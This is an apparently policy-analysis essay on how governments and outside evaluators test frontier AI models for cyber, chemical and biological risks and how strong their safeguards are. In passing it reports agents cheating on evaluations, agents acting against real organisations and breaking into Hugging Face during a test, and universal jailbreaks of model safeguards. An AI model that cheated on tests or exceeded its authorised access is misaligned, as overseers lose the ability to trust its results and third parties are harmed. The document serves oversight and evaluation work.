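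AISI's record offers some reassurance. It has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and it published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 shortly before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. Retaliation is a weak explanation, because Anthropic withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States. However, we can't tell from the bad news AISI has published what it has left out.

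Developers also have reasons to cooperate with an institute. They get free help from people with security clearances, and refusing access can be embarrassing. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 came up at Prime Minister's Questions within about a week of the launch. An institute that tests several companies' models can also keep working if it temporarily loses access to one company's. This gives it only limited protection because there are few frontier developers, and the White House reportedly approached two of them at once.

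In the June debate a peer described a different failure. He said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead regardless. He wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but didn't address his account of the findings. If he was right, AISI gave its warning without softening it, and Anthropic was free to ignore it.

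Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A British law would face the difficulty that most leading developers are American, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company.

A government can set conditions for selling in its market, as the EU does under the AI Act, and this works reasonably well for a product that the developer wants to sell there. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so Britain had no sale to forbid. Britain could have threatened to restrict Anthropic's other products, but then British companies might have lost tools they already relied on, including some for defending their own networks. And if US law prohibited Anthropic from sharing a model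 that British law required it to share, the company would have to break one law or the other.

A legal power to demand access would therefore be useful mainly against a developer that was stalling for commercial reasons. It would do little against a foreign government's ban, which Britain would have to resolve through diplomacy. The United States is the only country that could easily compel all the leading American developers, and at least one of them has asked it to. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing, with a power to block a model's release.

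### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. An institute usually tests a model near the end of its development, but embedded evaluators would also watch how the company trains it, report incidents and check whether staff follow the company's safety rules. Amodei wrote that they could check these practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

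Anthropic committed to employee-like access without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. But Reuters reported that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still negotiating for strict control over publication. They worried that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival, much as institutes worry about secondees. The parties discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic disputed that this account described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval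 over the full text of reports.

#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with these. METR's other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, can't see the embedded team's work (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

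Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic could therefore keep a critical review private, at least until it moves SecureBio to a higher tier.

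For a separate study, Anthropic supplied METR with internal data and let it interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Nobody could have established this by testing finished models alone. The finding matters to an institute planning its tests because dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than the previous year's models would suggest.

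Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates in the study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that "We redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the full details were commercially sensitive and that other companies would also learn from them how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, but both reasons apply to the same information, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular cut.

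#### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work sounds closer to consultancy than auditing.

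The fourth evaluator, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will get training data, records of rewards and access to intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed questions, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

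Apollo's contact with staff is more restricted. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely, although Apollo can suggest others. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

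Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thinks conversations with staff matter because they help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

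#### Could an institute do this instead?

Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose who evaluates them. METR takes no payment from them but gets free use of their models, and a company that disliked its reports could decline to invite it back. The institutes depend on the companies' goodwill in the same way.

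A government could send its own staff to developers, in a sort of reverse secondment. They would have security clearances and an employer that the developer couldn't replace. But staffing would be a serious problem, since placing six people at each of four developers would take 24 of AISI's hundred or so specialists. British staff inside an American company would also be foreign nationals, so another order like the one in June could lock them out. The US centre wouldn't have that problem, but it could hardly afford the staff on $10 million a year.

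### The White House accord

Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and one page long. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, to set up an internal team that checks the monitoring, and to have an independent board committee oversee both. They also agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.

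Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a government auditor or prescribe a method. Trump accurately called the approach "self-policing". A company could claim to have complied whether it hired a demanding auditor and gave it access to everything or hired a friendly one and showed it a few documents.

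OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and it may well be right. But those agreements fall short of what Altman promised 17 days before the signing, so the accord appears to be easier to meet than his promise.

Amodei has since argued that voluntary measures won't be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he listed embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law. Another principle would require government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test models, and would let a regulator ban the release of one that was too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei treats the five principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules.

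Amodei's company, Anthropic, already has embedded evaluators, so a law would impose new costs mostly on its competitors. But licensing would also address the main weakness of Anthropic's arrangement, because the government would help decide who was qualified to test models. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made AI safety legislation more likely. For now, developers choose their own evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators can see.

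## Measuring cyber-attack capability

Cyber-attack is probably the easiest catastrophic risk to test for, because an agent can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network without hurting anyone. AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared voluntarily in April 2026, is a good example of how an institute does this.

### The threat and the tasks

AISI wanted to know whether an AI agent could take over an organisation's network without supervision. A shortage of skilled hackers limits how many organisations a criminal group can attack at once. Agents that could do the same work would largely remove that limit.

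AISI began testing in 2023 by asking chatbots questions, and made its tests harder as models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It now uses short isolated tasks and long simulated attacks.

The short tasks are *capture-the-flag* challenges, a format that human hackers also use for practice. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a small simulated system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it. AISI has 96 of these tasks and uses 70 for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* groups the 70 by the experience a person would need: 18 are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for people with one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. No model could complete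 an expert task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

A real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence and recover from mistakes. To test whether AI agents can do this, AISI built *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps to control all of it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control systems.

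Ranges are more realistic than the short tasks, but they take longer to build, and in May 2026 AISI had only two. It therefore treats range results as weaker evidence when it compares models. A failed run on a range is also harder to interpret, because the agent may lack a particular hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan.

### The human baseline

A score means more if readers know how hard the task is for a person. The 20 hours that "The Last Ones" would take an expert is only AISI's estimate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on more than a third of the short tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. The human baseline is weakest for the longest tasks, which are the most important. Only six of the short tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them.

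How hard a task is for people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI model. Irregular, a private security-testing company that worked with OpenAI, groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. If the labels had matched how hard the challenges were for the model, its success rate would have fallen with each level.

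### Elicitation

To measure a model's full ability, testers give it suitable tools and switch off safeguards that would make it refuse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers tried again until it cooperated. Testers may also give agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it. In a later AISI test, this allowed agents to take unauthorised action against real organisations.

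Test results now depend heavily on the computing budget, which testers usually set in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Until recently a larger budget rarely changed the result, because models got stuck early and stayed stuck. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, found that this had changed with models released since November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed the history of their work, so that they could keep track of more of it and make use of the larger budget.

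A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would have reported that no model could complete the range. It gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per run, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so the published score is a minimum.

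In AISI's tests, success rates rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first because agents get enough time to finish, then rises when the extra money mostly goes to runs that will fail anyway. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, since a rich attacker may not care about efficiency.

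### Repeated runs and scoring

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers need several runs. AISI gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each short task and ten at "The Last Ones". *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, that would cost a little over $5,000 per model. The paper also found that 20 runs of only a million tokens each were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. Short runs are useful for ranking models, but they can't show which new tasks the better model will solve with a full token budget.

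A computer can count the flags an agent captures and the steps it completes, but a person has to check how the agent did it. AISI has pointed out that a bug in the test can stop a capable agent from succeeding. An agent that finds the answer online will also look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes and that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has got into the results. This is reassuring, but reviewers may have missed some cheating.

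How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

### What ten runs can show

Before Mythos Preview, the best model on "The Last Ones" was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" more often and became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts.

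| Model | Results published | Runs that finished "The Last Ones" | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Best publicly released closed model | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

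The last two results come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By then four publicly released closed models had finished the range. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17.

The intervals are wide because ten runs is a small sample. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower limit is about 7%, because a model with that long-run success rate would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. The upper limit is about 65%, where three or fewer successes would be equally unlikely.

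The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs and the first version in three of ten, but the difference could easily be luck. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The newer version also did better on "Cooling Tower", so it may well be more capable, but its six successes on "The Last Ones" don't establish that.

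AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. A run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, and the extra runs would be affordable at that price. Reading the transcripts would probably be the bigger burden. A large enough difference would still show up in ten runs. If Kimi K3 and the best closed model were equally good, a gap as wide as one success against seven would occur only about 2% of the time.

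Even without a comparison between models, a first completion proves that the model can do every step in the chain. Three completions in ten attempts are also very unlikely to be a fluke, because a model that finished 1% of the time would complete three or more in only about one of every 9,000 sets of ten attempts. An attacker may need to succeed only once, and even at a 7% success rate, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

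A first completion is stronger evidence that the new model is capable than that earlier models were not. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would also do that in about one of every 18 sets of ten. The average number of steps completed helps because it reflects how far the failed attempts got. But it also depends on where the designers put the hardest steps, since several models may stall at the same one.

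### The written judgement

The last stage is interpreting the results. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it was given network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

The transcripts made this judgement more accurate. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack that equipment.

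But the wording hides large differences between models. The British and American testers described Kimi K3, which finished once in ten runs, in almost the same sentence AISI had used for Mythos Preview. The sentence describes what a model can do at least once. A company deciding how urgently to improve its defences would also want to know how often the model succeeds and what each attempt costs.

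Developers sometimes judge a model against a threshold they set in advance. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra met this threshold. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but here OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the outcome.

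### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also uses the short tasks to estimate how soon the next model will be able to do more, since two ranges are too few to show a trend. It gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as the time a human expert needs for the task increases. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, meaning that AISI would expect the model to succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

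AISI then plots the horizons of the leading models by release date and fits an exponential curve,

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d},$$

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at eight months, which makes the horizon grow about 2.8-fold in a year. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold in a year.

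AISI regards the change as an acceleration. The February figure covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Some of the change may be noise, because each estimate rests on a small number of leading models, and the earlier one on even fewer. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out, and METR's separate results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

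Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. AISI can't explain the jump without details of the models' training, and it doesn't know whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The size of the jump is also uncertain because the models hardly ever failed. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. With so few failures, AISI can't identify the task length at which each model's success rate drops to 80%, so it knows only that their time horizons are long.

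The token budget also affects the trend. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old models with new ones, but new models gain more from a larger budget. According to AISI, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The same increase raises the horizon of the best models from roughly two hours to 14, though the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the test, and governments planning around 4.7 months should treat it as a cautious estimate of the pace.

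### Networks that fight back

Nobody defends the network in AISI's ranges. An agent can set off every alarm without consequences, and the designers always include a route to the end. In a real company, a clumsy first attempt might lead the security team to lock the agent out, so an attacker could not count on ten independent tries.

An undefended range doesn't test evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, and Irregular's results suggest that this limit matters. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at the company's tasks in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. The evidence is thin because the whole set has only 22 tasks.

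*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes adding AI defenders that monitor and strengthen the network and respond to attacks as they happen. In the paper's tests on ranges without such defenders, attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. AI defenders improve as models improve, so the test should stay difficult for longer. But a low score could then mean either a weak attacker or a strong defender. To compare attackers over time, testers would have to keep using the same defender, which would eventually become too easy to beat. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

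People also disagree about what counts as a well-defended target. OpenAI reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". Both findings may be right if the tests used different targets or gave the model different help, so reports on these tests need to list the defences that were switched on. In one of Irregular's successful browser attacks, for example, the testers had disabled a protection that ordinary users would have.

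### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all pass it, and this now happens within months. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, asks models to develop working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. In July 2026 the strongest models achieved the most serious kind of attack on about 20 of the 41, and by September Astra had a perfect score.

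Because the flaws were public, Astra might have seen solutions during training, which testers call *contamination*. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination doesn't explain all of its improvement. Testers have to keep updating a private test like this, since each new model may have trained on more recent material.

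Irregular tests models on current software and hardware instead of planting flaws for them to find. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the top category. With this many challenges, the difference is very unlikely to be luck, and better models could still score much higher. But successful tests uncover real flaws, and Irregular has to report these to the makers and keep the details secret until they are fixed, so outsiders can't check the work. After the makers fix the flaws, nobody can repeat the same test on the latest version.

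### From a test score to real damage

Even a perfect test would measure only one of the things an attacker needs. AISI starts its agents inside the network, while a criminal also has to obtain a capable model without safeguards, get into the network, and turn control of it into money or damage. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated the danger, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The comparison is a fair check on Anthropic's claim that its model was exceptional, but it provides little evidence about whether Mythos Preview is dangerous, since both models could be. The models would also look equal on tests where both score close to 100%, even if one were much better.

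Some evidence comes from real systems. When AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company with its own security staff. Neither case shows how often such attacks would succeed or how much harm criminals would do with them. To measure this, governments need records of actual attacks, including failed ones, which companies have little reason to publish.

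## Testing for chemical and biological misuse and the strength of safeguards

Tests for chemical and biological misuse are meant to help estimate *uplift*, which is how much more a malicious person could achieve with a model than without it. An institute can let an agent attack a simulated network from start to finish, but it can't ask anyone to make a weapon to see how much a chatbot helps. The tests therefore cover only parts of the problem, and people have to judge what the combined results imply about uplift.

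A person without the model still has search engines, textbooks and videos, so a model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Information is only a small part of what an attacker needs. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology research at the think tank RAND, explains in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that an attacker would also have to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She says the risk across this whole path is very hard to test, so researchers rely on "snapshots".

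### Exams and written instructions

The easiest way to test a model's knowledge is with an exam, and AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that models overtook the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% on the biology set, about 60% higher than the biologists' score. These seem to be AISI's latest general figures, and they cover no model released after October 2025.

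An exam is quick enough to repeat for every new model, but it tests the model's knowledge rather than what somebody could do with the model. The model's lead over biologists may also be partly due to its broader knowledge, since few biologists know every branch of their subject.

Troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what to do about it, are closer to the help a beginner needs. Experts scored 44% on AISI's biology version, and the best models scored about 83%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs taken in the laboratory. Other language models mark the troubleshooting answers, and AISI is still working on how to check their marking.

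AISI also asks models to write *protocols*, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. It scores them out of ten, and a protocol that scores below five lacks an essential component. To check the scores, AISI had some protocols tested in a laboratory. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

AISI then compared non-experts who used a frontier model to write a virology protocol with a group that had only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of their success rates is smaller than the ratio of their odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 0.25, and 4.7 times those odds corresponds to a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

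*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit across eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts the novices' underlying accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even those with AI got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

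### Novices in a laboratory

None of these tests involves laboratory work. For an untrained person, the main barrier in biology is often skill rather than knowledge, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done biology lab work. Such trials can take months to plan and run, but a developer may give an institute only weeks with a new model.

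*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

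The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

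Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval extends below 1, so AI may have had no effect or made success less likely, but they put the chance of at least some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

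| Test | Without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% (experts) | About 61% (model alone) | AISI |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% (experts) | About 83% (model alone) | AISI |
| Computer-based biology tasks | 5% (novices) | 17% (novices) | *Novice Uplift?*, on the study by Zhang and colleagues |
| Growing cells in a laboratory | 55.3% (novices) | 68.8% (novices) | Hong and colleagues |
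| Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% (novices) | 5.2% (novices) | Hong and colleagues |

The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but AI seems to help much less in the laboratory than in written tests. One likely reason is that novices don't know what to ask for. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though AISI had found that models were better than experts at interpreting them. The models also made frequent mistakes in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than to read about.

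### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

The trial was too small to rule out an effect that a government would care about. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", and the data support little more than that.

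The trial is even less informative about current models. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for about the last dozen sessions. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with a model from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because people are getting better at using AI, and specialised biology tools make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

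However, the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate tasks, so the few people who finished didn't show that they could have carried out a whole project alone.

Studying experts may also be more useful than studying novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more for the most extreme risks. This is plausible, because a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. But a trial with experts would be harder to run, because there are fewer of them to recruit and any task difficult enough to challenge them could come uncomfortably close to real weapons work.

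Institutes can use the same kind of trial for other risks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-participant trial on hacking that AISI commissioned.

### How hard the safeguards are to break

A model that could give serious uplift is less dangerous if its safeguards stop people from getting that uplift. Developers usually combine several kinds of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, running separate models that monitor conversations, and banning suspicious accounts.

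AISI's red team looks for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different forbidden requests. A jailbroken model might stop refusing but give worse answers, so AISI compares its answers with those of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards. It counts the jailbreak as strong only if the jailbroken model's answers are almost as accurate.

The main measure of a safeguard's strength is how long an expert needs to find a way past it. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The older one took 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours, and the team had to develop a new attack. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

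That figure compares only two systems, in the category that developers defend best, and AISI broke both. It also measures the time needed to discover an attack. If somebody publishes the method, the next person may need only minutes, as happened with the older system.

AISI found much weaker protection elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests unrelated to biology. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The effort a developer puts into its safeguards seems to matter more.

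Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a computer does most of the searching, testers will also need to report how many attempts an attack takes and how many alarms it triggers, because developers can ban users who trigger too many.

### Reporting, repairing and testing again

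AISI started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also exempted the testers from account bans and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again.

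AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining the monitoring models. Towards the end of the testing, universal jailbreaks required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many warnings. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that OpenAI would probably notice and eventually ban a real attacker who tried the same thing.

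AISI and the US centre tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the two institutes examined several versions, before and after release. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses one by one, but it redesigned the system in response to one universal jailbreak because a narrow fix would have left similar attacks open. Anthropic showed the testers its classifiers' scores so they could see how close each attempt had come to succeeding.

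Almost all of this information comes from the companies, which wanted to present the work as a success. AISI's account, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but it gives no results. Still, both companies admitted that government testers had found flaws in the companies' own systems, and they had little reason to make that up.

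Extra access makes the results harder to interpret. A criminal can't read the monitor's reasoning or switch off account bans, so some of the flaws AISI found would have been very hard for an outsider to discover. But a criminal has no deadline, and thousands of people can try to break a product once it is on sale.

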